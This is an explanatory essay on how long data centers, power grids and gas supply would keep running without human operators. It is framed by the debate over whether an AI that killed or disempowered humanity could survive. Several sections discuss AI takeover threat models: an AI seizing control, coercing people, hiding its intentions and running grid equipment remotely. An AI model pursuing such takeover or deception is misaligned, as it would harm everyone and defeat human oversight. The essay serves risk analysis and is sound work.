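# Which infrastructure failure would first halt an AI left without human operators

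## What an AI needs in order to run, and what it means for it to halt

An AI model is software that runs on computer chips in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. The chips need electricity and cooling, the building needs links to the outside world, and all of this equipment breaks from time to time. People currently keep it working by balancing the electricity grid, delivering fuel, repairing pumps and replacing dead servers. If they all stopped working at once, a running AI would continue for some time and then halt. How long it would last and which piece of infrastructure would fail first are engineering questions, although most of the people who have raised them were arguing about whether an advanced AI could survive without humanity.

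### How a large model runs

ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on large language models. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that developers set by training the model on text. To answer a query, a computer splits the query into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this arithmetic. These chips carry out many simple operations at the same time.

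To run at a useful speed, a model needs enough hardware to hold all its weights in memory right beside the chips. A model with one trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Five accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold the weights, and a server with eight has room left over for the text in progress. A single machine the size of a large suitcase can therefore hold a complete working copy. Serving more users takes more copies, but they work independently, so if one server fails, the others keep running.

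Training is a much bigger job. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for each weight and each token of training text. For the trillion-weight model and 20 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An accelerator that manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about 3,800 years; 15,000 of them would need about three months. Writing one token of an answer takes roughly two operations per weight, which the same accelerator gets through in two milliseconds. (These are round numbers for illustration, and many current models use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers both figures.)

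The chips in a training run also have to stay synchronized. Each one works out, from its own slice of the text, how the weights should change, and then they all pool their results and apply the same update before any of them starts its next slice. One failed chip or broken link can therefore stop the whole run. Engineers save the state of the run at intervals so that they can replace the failed part with a spare and restart from the last save. If there are no spares, software can sometimes regroup the surviving chips into a smaller run, provided the developers prepared for that.

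An accelerator sits inside a server along with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network cards. Servers slide into racks, which are steel cabinets with shared power and cooling connections, and rows of racks fill a hall. Electricity reaches the site over high-voltage lines. Transformers lower the voltage, and equipment in each rack or server converts the alternating current to the direct current that chips use. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) usually sits between the grid and the racks. If grid power fails, its batteries power the data center for seconds or minutes while diesel generators start.

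Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. A modern accelerator can draw about a kilowatt, as much as a small room heater, in a package that fits in one hand. Fans or circulating liquid must remove that heat continuously, and pumps then move it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. If the flow stops, the chip gets hotter, slows down and then switches itself off to avoid damage. The pumps and fans also run on electricity, so a power failure stops the cooling too.

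An AI needs very fast links inside the building to join the accelerators of a training run, and fiber-optic cables outside it to carry queries in and answers out. It also needs regular repair, because fans wear out, drives fail, and coolant leaks. Technicians fix these faults before they accumulate, using spare parts from factories that have their own operating requirements.

### Two cases and three kinds of halt

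The absence of people can mean two things here. In the unattended case, nobody is in any control room or on any site, and the AI takes no action to keep equipment running. Automatic controls still work as configured, so thermostats regulate temperature and backup generators start by themselves. In the remote-only case, the AI can also send commands to networked equipment, for instance to open a breaker at a substation or to switch off half the servers to save fuel. In both cases, nobody does physical work such as tightening bolts or refilling tanks.

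The word "halt" is also ambiguous. A training halt is the end of a large training run. A site halt is when one data center stops operating. A last-copy halt is when no copy of the AI is running anywhere.

Suppose a data center has 20,000 accelerators. A training run uses 16,000 of them, and the other 4,000 answer queries in servers of eight, each server holding a full copy of the model. If a cooling pump fails and 8,000 of the training accelerators overheat and switch off, the training run halts, but the site does not, because the 500 servers answering queries still hold working copies. The AI is also far from losing its last copy. If the building then lost power for good, the site would halt, but any copies in other cities would keep running.

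When the last running copy of an AI halts, its weights remain on storage drives, which keep their contents for a long time without power. But with nobody on site and no running copy to send commands, the halt is permanent unless some equipment restarts automatically when power returns.

### Why the shortest-lived need decides

A server needs electricity, cooling and working chips all at the same time. Engineers describe needs like these as being in series, like links in a chain. Each has a hold-up time, meaning how long it keeps working after its own input of fuel, water or repair stops. For a chain of such needs, the time to a site halt is the smallest of the hold-up times:

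$$T_{\text{site}} = \min(T_{\text{power}},\ T_{\text{cooling}},\ T_{\text{chips}})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that power lasts 5 days, cooling equipment 40 days and chips 1,500 days. The site stops on day 5. Doubling the life of the power supply would keep it running until day 10, but doubling the life of the chips would make no difference. Power fails first unless it is made to last more than 40 days, in which case cooling does.

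Generators that start when the grid fails add their running time to the grid's, so $T_{\text{power}}$ is roughly the time until the grid fails plus the time the fuel in the tank lasts. The sum holds only if the grid and the generators do not fail together. Backups usually fall short because of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly independent units. For example, two generators that draw on the same contaminated fuel tank are likely to fail together, so the protection they give is closer to that of one generator than two.

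Nobody knows exactly how long each thing an AI needs would last without operators, and they are less likely to all last than any one of them is. If an AI needs four things, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of lasting a month, the chance that all four last is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

Which needs matter also depends on what counts as a halt. A site that loses its outside fiber can keep computing but cannot serve distant users or coordinate with other sites. Chips fail one at a time, so a training run that needs thousands of them may end long before the last server that can hold a copy of the AI fails.

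### How long an AI would last without people: the dispute

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, compared losing a conflict with such a system to everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, answered in a blog post that killing all humans would be "suicide" for the AI.

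The argument is that AI systems need electricity from an external grid, where people run the power plants and make and install replacement parts. The chips also wear out, within five to seven years by AI Impacts' estimate. Making new ones takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains, and much of the knowledge in that chain exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An advanced AI might be able to learn all of this, but it could not be confident that it had without testing itself, and people would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacture far more easily than they would notice deceptive intentions. It might instead coerce or persuade the people with the right skills, but it would need all of them, and they are scattered over the world.

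According to AI Impacts, the argument's main condition is that the AI has long-term goals, since only such an AI has a reason to care whether it survives. An AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize control, though AI Impacts concedes that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide.

I think the argument establishes that an AI with long-term goals must eventually replace the work that people do, but it gives very little indication of how soon. A reader complained in a comment under the post that an AI would obviously need living humans for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how much longer.

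Informal debate online has the same gap. One participant expected the power to fail within days or weeks of everyone dying. Another replied that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run by themselves for weeks or months, and that solar panels need hardly any attention. They added that an AI with control of networked equipment could run much of the grid or shut it down in an orderly way, and that a data center with its own power plant has little need for the rest of the grid. The first participant then accepted that months was plausible. Neither side gave a source for the durations.

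A third position in that debate is that an AI able to kill everyone would also be improving fast, so it would need the old infrastructure only for the weeks or months it took to build robots or something better. On this view, the infrastructure only has to last until the AI can replace it. A grid that runs for a month would be enough for an AI that needs a week to build a replacement, but not for one that needs ten years.

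In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, industry and robots behind them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is a much stronger condition than staying on for a while. Merely to avoid powering down, she writes, the AIs would have to run swarms of robots that maintain the power infrastructure and the buildings around the chips. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

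*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee gives AI less than a 10 percent chance of no longer needing humans within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts 10 to 20 percent on never. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. They disagree about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly lack good enough control software, which AI progress should supply. Lee thinks their bodies aren't dexterous or durable enough, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week can't replace a worker. He also expects some jobs, such as replacing fiber on telephone poles or attending to a mine in Chile, to keep needing a person on site.

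RAND, an American research institute that works largely on security, found the same dependence when it studied whether an AI could cause human extinction. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate climate change as ways to kill everyone (covered in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, May 2025). In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, lists four things an AI would need: an objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that pose the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. RAND concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The AI would need the last because extinction would be slow. Survivors would isolate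 themselves, so it would have to keep acting after society and the power grid had begun to collapse.

That reasoning assumes the AI attacks first and takes control afterwards, if at all. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could leave people working in the power plants for as long as it needed them. I find this limited point convincing, and it means that a short hold-up time protects people against a sudden massacre but much less against a slow loss of control.

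An AI's dependence on people also matters when no one is killed, because it gives people bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Aydin Mohseni, 2026) models this with humans and an AI dividing one unit of resources. Here θ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps when people get too little to go on working, so θ = 0 is complete dependence and θ = 1 is complete independence. An AI with no concern for people can take everything and produce in proportion to θ, or leave people a share *x* that keeps them working and produce in proportion to 1 − *x*. It gains by sharing only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People need a share that leaves them at least as well off as before AI. If AI triples what people get out of their resources, a third is enough. So, provided a third also keeps people working, a deal that benefits both sides exists only while θ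 is below two thirds.

In this model θ is a single number that does not vary over time. But an AI whose data centers would run unattended for a month has a θ near 1 for that month and near 0 afterwards, and how much leverage people have depends on what the AI could do in that month.

Vermeer has since complained, in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because each contains critical assumptions that nobody can test. How long a power station runs without staff is easier to test. Yet most writers in this dispute simply assert that systems would last days, weeks or months. AI Impacts is a rare exception, since it gives a figure for the lifetime of chips. These durations can be checked against operating records, fuel stocks and past blackouts, starting with the grid.

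## How long a power grid stays balanced with nobody in the control room

A power grid stores almost no electricity, so power stations have to supply, second by second, as much as customers use. Two quantities show whether they are keeping up. The first is frequency, the number of times a second that the alternating current swings back and forth, which is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. It rises when generation exceeds demand, falls when generation is short, and is practically the same throughout an interconnection, an area whose generators all turn in step. The second is voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, which varies from place to place. Generators and customers' equipment disconnect themselves to avoid damage when either quantity strays too far from normal. If those disconnections disturb the grid enough to cause more of them, the result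 is called a cascade.

Several mechanisms resist this, at very different speeds:

| Time after a disturbance | What acts | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| First few seconds | Inertia of spinning generators | No |
| Seconds to half a minute | Governors and voltage regulators at power stations | No |
| Half a minute to about 15 minutes | Automatic generation control | Not until the plants it steers run out of room |
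| Minutes to half an hour | Redispatch after a fault; switching reactors and capacitors | Mostly |
| Hours to a day | Scheduling plants for the next day | Yes |

### The automatic steps

Most power stations turn a heavy rotor. If a large customer suddenly drops off, the turbines go on pushing as hard as before, and the surplus power goes into spinning the rotors faster. The kinetic energy of a rotor grows with the square of its speed, so a 1 percent rise in speed takes up about 2 percent more energy. That is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the initial change of frequency:

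$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\Delta P \times f_0}{2E_k}$$

Here ΔP is the surplus of generation over demand (negative for a shortfall), f₀ is the normal frequency, and E_k is the total kinetic energy of the rotors.

Suppose 3,000 MW of demand disappears at once. The stored energy changes hour by hour with the plants that happen to be running, so the values here are round assumptions. A large turbine and its generator typically store about four seconds' worth of their full output. On a busy day the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rockies, might have 400,000 MW of such machines turning, which store 1.6 million MW-seconds. Texas has its own, much smaller interconnection. With 50,000 MW turning, it would store 200,000. The frequency then starts to rise by

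$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 60}{2 \times 1{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.06\ \text{Hz per second}$$

in the east and by 0.45 Hz per second in Texas. If nothing else reacted, it would be half a hertz too high after nine seconds in the east, but after little more than one second in Texas.

Turbine governors react to frequency changes within seconds. A governor is a controller that closes the turbine's steam, gas or water valve when the frequency rises and opens it when the frequency falls. A common setting is a 5 percent droop, meaning that a frequency 5 percent above normal would take the machine from full output to zero. On a 60 Hz grid, 5 percent is 3 Hz, so a deviation of 0.05 Hz changes the machine's output by about 1.7 percent of its maximum. Across an interconnection, these changes add up to thousands of megawatts, even though many plants run at a fixed output or ignore small deviations.

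Governors stop the drift but leave the frequency slightly off. Automatic generation control then corrects it without operator action. Every few seconds, a computer in the control center compares the frequency and the power flowing to and from neighboring areas with their target values, then signals selected plants to raise or lower their output. This works only if the computer and its data links are working and the selected plants have room to adjust in the direction needed.

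Texas shows how well this works on a small interconnection. Faults on the coast repeatedly knocked out one large industrial customer between November 2020 and March 2023. During these events, ERCOT (2024), the Texas grid operator, recorded frequencies as high as about 60.11 Hz and recovery times of seven minutes.

### What waits for an operator

When a line fails, relays disconnect it in a fraction of a second, and its power shifts immediately onto the lines around it. The relays do not adjust the weakened grid, so operators then lower the output of some plants and raise that of others (redispatch) to keep the next failure from overloading anything. American rules allow at most half an hour for this where an overload could set off a cascade. Software does much of the calculation, and in many control rooms operators check its proposals and send them out. An unattended grid would probably survive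 the first line failure, and perhaps several more if they were far apart, but each would leave it with less spare capacity.

Grids also need people to control voltage, which depends on reactive power, a flow of energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the wires without doing any work. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Generators adjust automatically within limits. Beyond those limits, operators switch in shunt capacitors, which supply reactive power, or shunt reactors, which are coils of wire that absorb it. Some grids have automated the switching.

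The operators' slowest job is deciding which plants will run the next day. A large steam plant takes hours to start, so operators usually set the schedule the afternoon before, using a demand forecast and plant owners' offers. If everyone vanished, the existing schedule would last roughly half a day to a day and a half. After that, nobody would tell plants to start for the morning or shut down for the night.

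### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

A voltage problem brought down the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal in the spring of 2025, while people were at work in both control rooms. The timeline comes from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which 49 experts produced for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), which describes their findings in detail.

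In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left less power flowing on more lines, and the voltage rose. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the voltage dipped during the swings.

From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly, and large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to what they generated, so they absorbed less of it just as the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and within another two seconds 928 MW more disconnected in several provinces. Each plant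 that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. According to Digital Substation, an engineering publication, the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, which was 32 seconds after the transformer tripped. Spain had lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW.

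The last automatic defense, which disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency drops, worked as designed in both Spain and Portugal but did not help. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, likewise concluded that its own defenses activated as planned but could not contain this kind of incident. These defenses are meant for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers does not bring down a high voltage, and it takes still more load off the lines. More spinning mass would not have saved the grid either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with Europe when the stored energy was much higher.

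Connecting more shunt reactors might have prevented the cascade. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest was available, but operators switch it by hand and did not have time. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommended automatic switching.

Operators do most of their useful work before an emergency, by keeping the voltage well away from the level at which plants disconnect. In this case they could not act fast enough, and the steps they had taken against the oscillations helped to raise the voltage, so a staffed control room is less of a safeguard than one might think. But without operators, every hand-switched reactor and capacitor would stay in its last position while demand went on changing.

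### Northern Virginia, 2024 and 2026

Data centers can also cause this kind of trouble by disconnecting from the grid all at once. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried three times to switch it back on, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds, but in that time the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and about 1,500 MW of data centers switched to their own backup power. These figures are from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate data center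 connections at 25 to 30 substations, none of which were disconnected by utility equipment.

The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by removing shunt capacitors. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous. Spanish plants, by comparison, only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt network, which is 9 or 10 percent above normal. American plants have their own settings, but a 7 percent excess that nobody corrects leaves an uncomfortably small margin.

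For an AI, the reason the load stayed off the grid matters more than the size of the loss. Many data centers count voltage dips, and if three occur within about a minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. Without operators, nobody would reconnect these sites, so one badly timed fault could leave a data center running on its diesel supply while the grid still worked. A common type of backup system that combines a flywheel with a diesel engine also usually needs a person to switch it back, even after a single dip.

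A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one occurred at about 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid from Washington to Chicago, a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected at once. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Its control center cut generation and used reactive power resources to lower the voltage. It brought the balance back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard is 30 minutes. McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, that Ting Labs, whose sensors measure household voltage, detected the disturbance as far away as Chicago.

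It is unclear whether the grid would have recovered alone. PJM emphasizes how quickly its operators acted. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), written for the regional reliability organization in Texas, credits "existing control systems", which Henry says took longer than usual. He is probably close to right about frequency. If 1,500 MW pushed the Eastern Interconnection up by 0.047 Hz, 3,800 MW would push it up by roughly 0.12 Hz, which governors and automatic generation control can handle as long as enough plants have room to turn down. Recovery is less certain for voltage. The second wave shows that disconnections can cause more disconnections, as they did in Spain, although here customers disconnected rather than generators. Without intervention, the voltage might have settled slightly high, or it might have caused a third wave of disconnections.

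NERC had already published a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on 4 May 2026. Level 3 is the highest of NERC's three alert levels and needs its board's approval (Lauby, *NERC Large Load Actions*, 2026). An earlier inquiry had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers. The alert's seven "essential actions" include collecting data on each data center's protection settings, studying which faults would make it drop out, testing new sites before they open, and correcting settings so that ordinary faults no longer make sites drop out. Grid companies should also install fault recorders and set up direct communication with the sites so that operators can send them instructions. Companies had to report back by 3 August, but there is no penalty for leaving the actions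 undone.

Of these measures, better settings would still help an unattended grid, but a line for giving instructions would be useless with nobody there to give them. In July 2026 the US federal energy regulator ordered binding standards, the first of them due by the end of the year. PJM doesn't expect the part that would make data centers stay connected through a fault until 2027. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by a data center engineer, reports that Texas's own rules on this took effect on 1 August.

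### Would North America be dark within a day?

The best-known estimate for the whole grid comes from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, where a reader asked how long his electricity would last if most people turned into zombies. Una, a staff writer who had spent many months in power plant control rooms, guessed that a sudden disaster would cause scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, make much of the system unstable within 12, and cut power to most of the United States and Canada within 24, except for rare pockets near hydroelectric plants. She would be surprised if more than a few sites were still producing power after a week.

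She expected many coal plants to trip within 12 to 18 hours because individual plants need attention. She also argued that local failures spread across the grid, and pointed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which shut down more than 265 power plants and 508 generating units in the United States and Canada despite everything the operators did.

The August 2003 blackout in North America is close to a test of an unattended control room. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, failed shortly after 2 p.m., and the operators did not realize it. Over the next two hours, several high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, and nobody rebalanced the flows. Just after 4 p.m. the failures cascaded, spreading over parts of eight states and Ontario in minutes. One control room losing track of its grid for two hours was enough to cause this, but the afternoon was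 warm and a power station was already out of service. Control rooms have lost their alarms on other days without anyone outside noticing.

Una also says that an island in western New York, which kept nearly 6,000 MW running, would not have formed unless people had worked to isolate it. This is probably too strong. The cascade moved too fast for anyone to choose the island's boundaries, so automatic relays must have made most of the cuts. People mattered more afterwards, when somebody had to keep the island balanced.

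Her estimate leaves out changes in demand. No one has measured how demand would change without people, but the strictest lockdowns of 2020 give a hint. Electricity use fell by a tenth or more in several European countries, even though people were still at home. If people vanished, refrigerators and thermostats would keep running, as would any lamp left on. Cooking would stop, factories would jam or stand idle, and the usual morning and evening peaks would disappear. Data centers would be among the steadiest users left, at least until their training runs failed, although they would no longer use power to answer people's questions.

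Lower and flatter demand removes one common cause of blackouts, a shortage of power. In *The October Tell*, the blogger kilovar1959 counts seven events up to mid-October 2026 for which PJM needed an emergency order from the Department of Energy, mostly to let plants run beyond their permits. A grid with far fewer customers would need few such orders.

But lower demand makes the opposite problems, high frequency and high voltage, worse. Once plants have turned down to their minimum output, governors and automatic generation control can't reduce generation any further. The frequency then rises until some plants trip. If too many trip at once, it falls, and automatic systems start to disconnect customers. Lightly loaded lines also push the voltage up, as in Spain. Coal plants that ran out of fuel would remove some of the surplus, but not necessarily where or when that would help.

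How often does a grid need a human action to avoid a cascade? There is no good count, but two records from Virginia mark out a range. The first is the three losses of 1,500 MW or more in the two years to July 2026, or about 0.004 a day. If only events of that size were dangerous, and they came at random, the chance of getting through a month without one would be nearly 90 percent. The second is a much more frequent warning that the utility Dominion reported to its regulator, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Dominion puts Virginia grid utilization at 41% in filing* (2026). These warnings mark conditions in which the ordinary remedies might not be enough if something else failed. Dominion's area had 172 of them in 2026 up to the filing in mid-October, against eight in all of 2023, and they were concentrated in the data center corridors. That is about 0.6 a day:

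$$P(\text{no warning in } t \text{ days}) = e^{-0.6t}$$

which gives 55 percent for one day and about 1.5 percent for a week.

Neither figure is the chance of a collapse, because a warning does no harm unless the next failure happens. Warnings also bunch together on bad days, so the chance of a quiet week is higher than the formula gives. But the figures cover only one utility's area within a larger interconnection, large losses are only one of many kinds of trouble, and a grid that nobody repairs gets weaker with each fault.

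On this evidence, an unattended grid could fail in a few hours if people vanished on a bad afternoon, and it could plausibly last several days in mild weather with plenty of hydroelectric power. Una's estimate of 24 hours is a reasonable middle, though perhaps slightly short, and it fits when the last schedule would run out. The weeks or months that some people in the online debate had in mind apply to individual plants, which can outlast the grid only if they can run disconnected from it. A plant that suddenly loses its grid usually has nowhere to send its power and shuts down.

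### Why a dead grid would stay dead

Most large power stations need electricity to pump water into the boiler, blow air and run the control system before the generator produces anything. So operators begin a black start, the restart of a dead grid, with the few plants that can start alone, typically hydroelectric stations or gas turbines started by diesel engines or batteries. Such a plant energizes a line to a larger plant, which then starts. Meanwhile operators connect customers a block at a time, because a small powered section of the grid, called an island, needs some load to be stable and too much at once will stall it. Refrigerators and air conditioners in a district that has been dark for hours will also all switch on together. When two islands are steady, operators match their frequencies and join them.

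Many of these steps failed in Spain, even with full crews and a plan. Power Magazine lists unsuccessful attempts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and neighboring zones had to re-energize all six areas. Some black-start units were hard to start. Solar plants that operators could not control reconnected by themselves and destabilized the isolated sections of grid being restored. Phones failed at local network companies and power stations, but the national operators' phones kept working. Portugal restored its transmission grid at 00:22 the next morning, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain did so at about 4:00, after about 15 and a half hours. The expert panel has since recommended black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of independent communications for operators and key generators.

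Without crews, most of this work would not begin. Someone has to inspect equipment that tripped, reset relays that lock out until a person clears them, and open breakers at substations where remote control has failed. An AI with remote access might do part of the switching, but only briefly, because the batteries that power a substation's breakers and controls typically last about eight hours without grid power. Spain's restoration also relied heavily on outside help. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, credits the connections to France and Morocco, along with hydroelectric plants. If nobody were left to run the French and Moroccan grids, those connections would probably carry no power.

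## How long each kind of power plant runs unattended, and how its fuel arrives

The estimate that an unattended grid would last roughly a day assumes that most power plants keep running until the grid fails, but some would probably stop sooner. A coal plant needs a bulldozer driver to move its coal, and a gas plant needs pressure in a pipeline that may start a thousand kilometers away, while a hydroelectric plant needs little more than water. Nearly all plants also need a working grid to feed, so the durations below assume the grid is still up.

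Una based her guess for the whole grid on estimates for each kind of plant. She made those estimates in the early 2000s, using her own judgment as an engineer and what pipeline experts and two nuclear operators told her. Nobody has tested them, because utilities don't leave working plants unattended to see how long they run.

The mix of plants has also changed since Una wrote, and gas now matters most. Gas supplied 13 percent of American electricity in 2000 and 35.5 percent in 2018, according to *Dynamic Linepack Depletion Models for Natural Gas Pipeline Networks* (Chevalier and Wu, 2020), and it now supplies about 40 percent. Coal has fallen from about 51 percent when she wrote to about a sixth, while nuclear power still supplies just under a fifth. Wind and solar, which Una could treat as negligible, together supply about a sixth.

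### Gas plants and the gas inside the pipeline

Most gas plants burn their fuel in a turbine that resembles a jet engine. A simple-cycle plant lets the hot exhaust escape, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam for a second turbine. In a normal shift, operators start and stop units, adjust their output when the grid operator instructs them to, and watch temperatures and vibration. The controls automatically shut a turbine down if the gas pressure drops, the exhaust gets too hot, the shaft shakes too much, or the grid's frequency strays too far.

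Una worked at a simple-cycle plant that ran for three days at a time with almost no attention, except that somebody lowered the output at night and raised it in the morning. She expected combined-cycle plants to last only a day or two, because the steam equipment adds controls and moving parts.

Fuel is the weaker point, because many gas plants store none on site. (Some can switch to oil, but their tanks rarely hold more than a few days' supply.) They depend on linepack, which the American Gas Association (2022) defines as the volume of gas in the whole pipeline system at a given moment. Gas is compressible, so customers can take out more than producers put in for a while, and the pressure falls as they do. The amount they can draw before the pressure gets too low is roughly

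$$V_{\text{usable}} = V_{\text{pipe}} \times \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_0}$$

where *V*<sub>pipe</sub> is the space inside the pipe, *p*₁ the starting pressure, *p*₂ the lowest pressure customers can use and *p*₀ atmospheric pressure. (Real gas packs a little more tightly than this.) Take a pipe 0.9 meters wide inside and 100 kilometers long, which holds 64,000 cubic meters. If the pressure falls from 69 to 45 times atmospheric, customers get about 1.5 million cubic meters. An efficient 1,000 MW plant burns about 180,000 cubic meters an hour, so this would last it more than eight hours if it were the only customer. But a busy pipe of that size delivers about a million cubic meters an hour to all its customers together, and at that rate the reserve lasts an hour and a half.

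A whole network should last longer than this single pipe, because supply rarely stops everywhere at once. How much longer is hard to calculate, because pipeline models often assume that one point in the network can always hold its pressure, as if it had an unlimited reserve of gas. Chevalier and Wu removed that assumption from a 20-node model of the Belgian network, which let them follow the linepack until it ran out. *Control of Line Pack in Natural Gas System* (2023) simulated the closure of one of a network's two sources. The time until the pressure first fell below its limit depended on when the source closed, because linepack varies with customers' demand. The low pressures all appeared in the south, far from the remaining source.

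A compressor failure does less harm than the loss of a gas source. *Comparative Analysis of Linepack Impact in Hydrogen and Natural Gas Networks* (2026) simulated a compressor failure in which pressure stayed high enough for most customers, but three lost some or all of their gas, one of them for 10.5 hours. The networks it modeled were small and idealized, so they are only a rough guide to how a real pipeline would behave.

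The experts Una consulted thought pipelines in most regions would keep their pressure for one to three days without people, or less if the controls lost power. That is much longer than the hour and a half in the single-pipe example, but it is a fair guess because gas would keep flowing in until equipment along the way failed.

### Compressors and wells

Friction slows the gas and lowers its pressure as it travels, so pipelines have compressor stations every 40 to 70 miles to push it along. According to the Pipeline & Gas Journal (2019), a typical station on an American interstate line has two compressors, one running and one in reserve, and the pressure in the pipe is between 800 and 1,200 pounds per square inch.

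Most compressors burn gas from the pipeline they serve, so they can keep running during a blackout. *Research Identifies Percentage of U.S. Natural Gas Pipelines Vulnerable to Electric Outages* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2023) examined nearly 1,500 compressor stations and found that about 10 percent are electric. Their compressors are usually too large for backup generators to be practical, so they stop when the grid does. In the study's models, cutting the power to a single station could force more than 2,000 MW of gas plants offline, about twice the output of a large reactor. A local blackout can therefore lower gas pressure, which stops power plants and can spread the blackout.

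Compressor stations also break down for ordinary reasons. Pipeline companies can monitor their systems and start or stop some equipment remotely, but somebody has to drive out for the rest. When a station fails, the responses that the American Gas Association lists all require people. Control room staff manage the linepack, crews may build a bypass around the station, regulators may let stations upstream run at higher pressure, and trucks may bring in liquefied or compressed gas.

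The wells probably need attention sooner than the pipelines do. Field workers drive out to check wells every day. Many wells bring up water along with the gas, and trucks haul it away from storage tanks. When a tank is full, the well shuts off automatically, as happened in the southwestern cold snap of 2011, when icy roads kept trucks away. The time a tank takes to fill depends on its size and how much water comes up with the gas, but some wells would shut off within days. Gas in underground storage could replace part of the loss, but only at the rate the last human operators had set.

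### Texas, February 2021

The storm that hit Texas and its neighbors in February 2021 is the closest thing to a test of the gas system under stress. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, found that 1,045 generating units in the region had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts between 8 and 20 February. Freezing equipment caused 44 percent of these, and fuel problems, nearly all of them gas shortages, caused 31 percent. Another 21 percent were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell.

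On 17 February Texas produced 70 percent less gas than its January average, and production in the 48 contiguous states had fallen from 90.8 to 65.4 billion cubic feet a day in nine days. Cold weather caused 58 percent of the lost production, including wells that owners closed as a precaution and sites that crews could not reach on icy roads. Loss of electricity at gas facilities caused a little over a fifth. Some of these facilities lost power because grid operators ordered rolling blackouts without knowing that the affected circuits fed wells and gas-processing plants. But the gas shortage began before operators cut off any customers. By 14 February, 60 percent of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel had already had outages, reduced output or failed starts.

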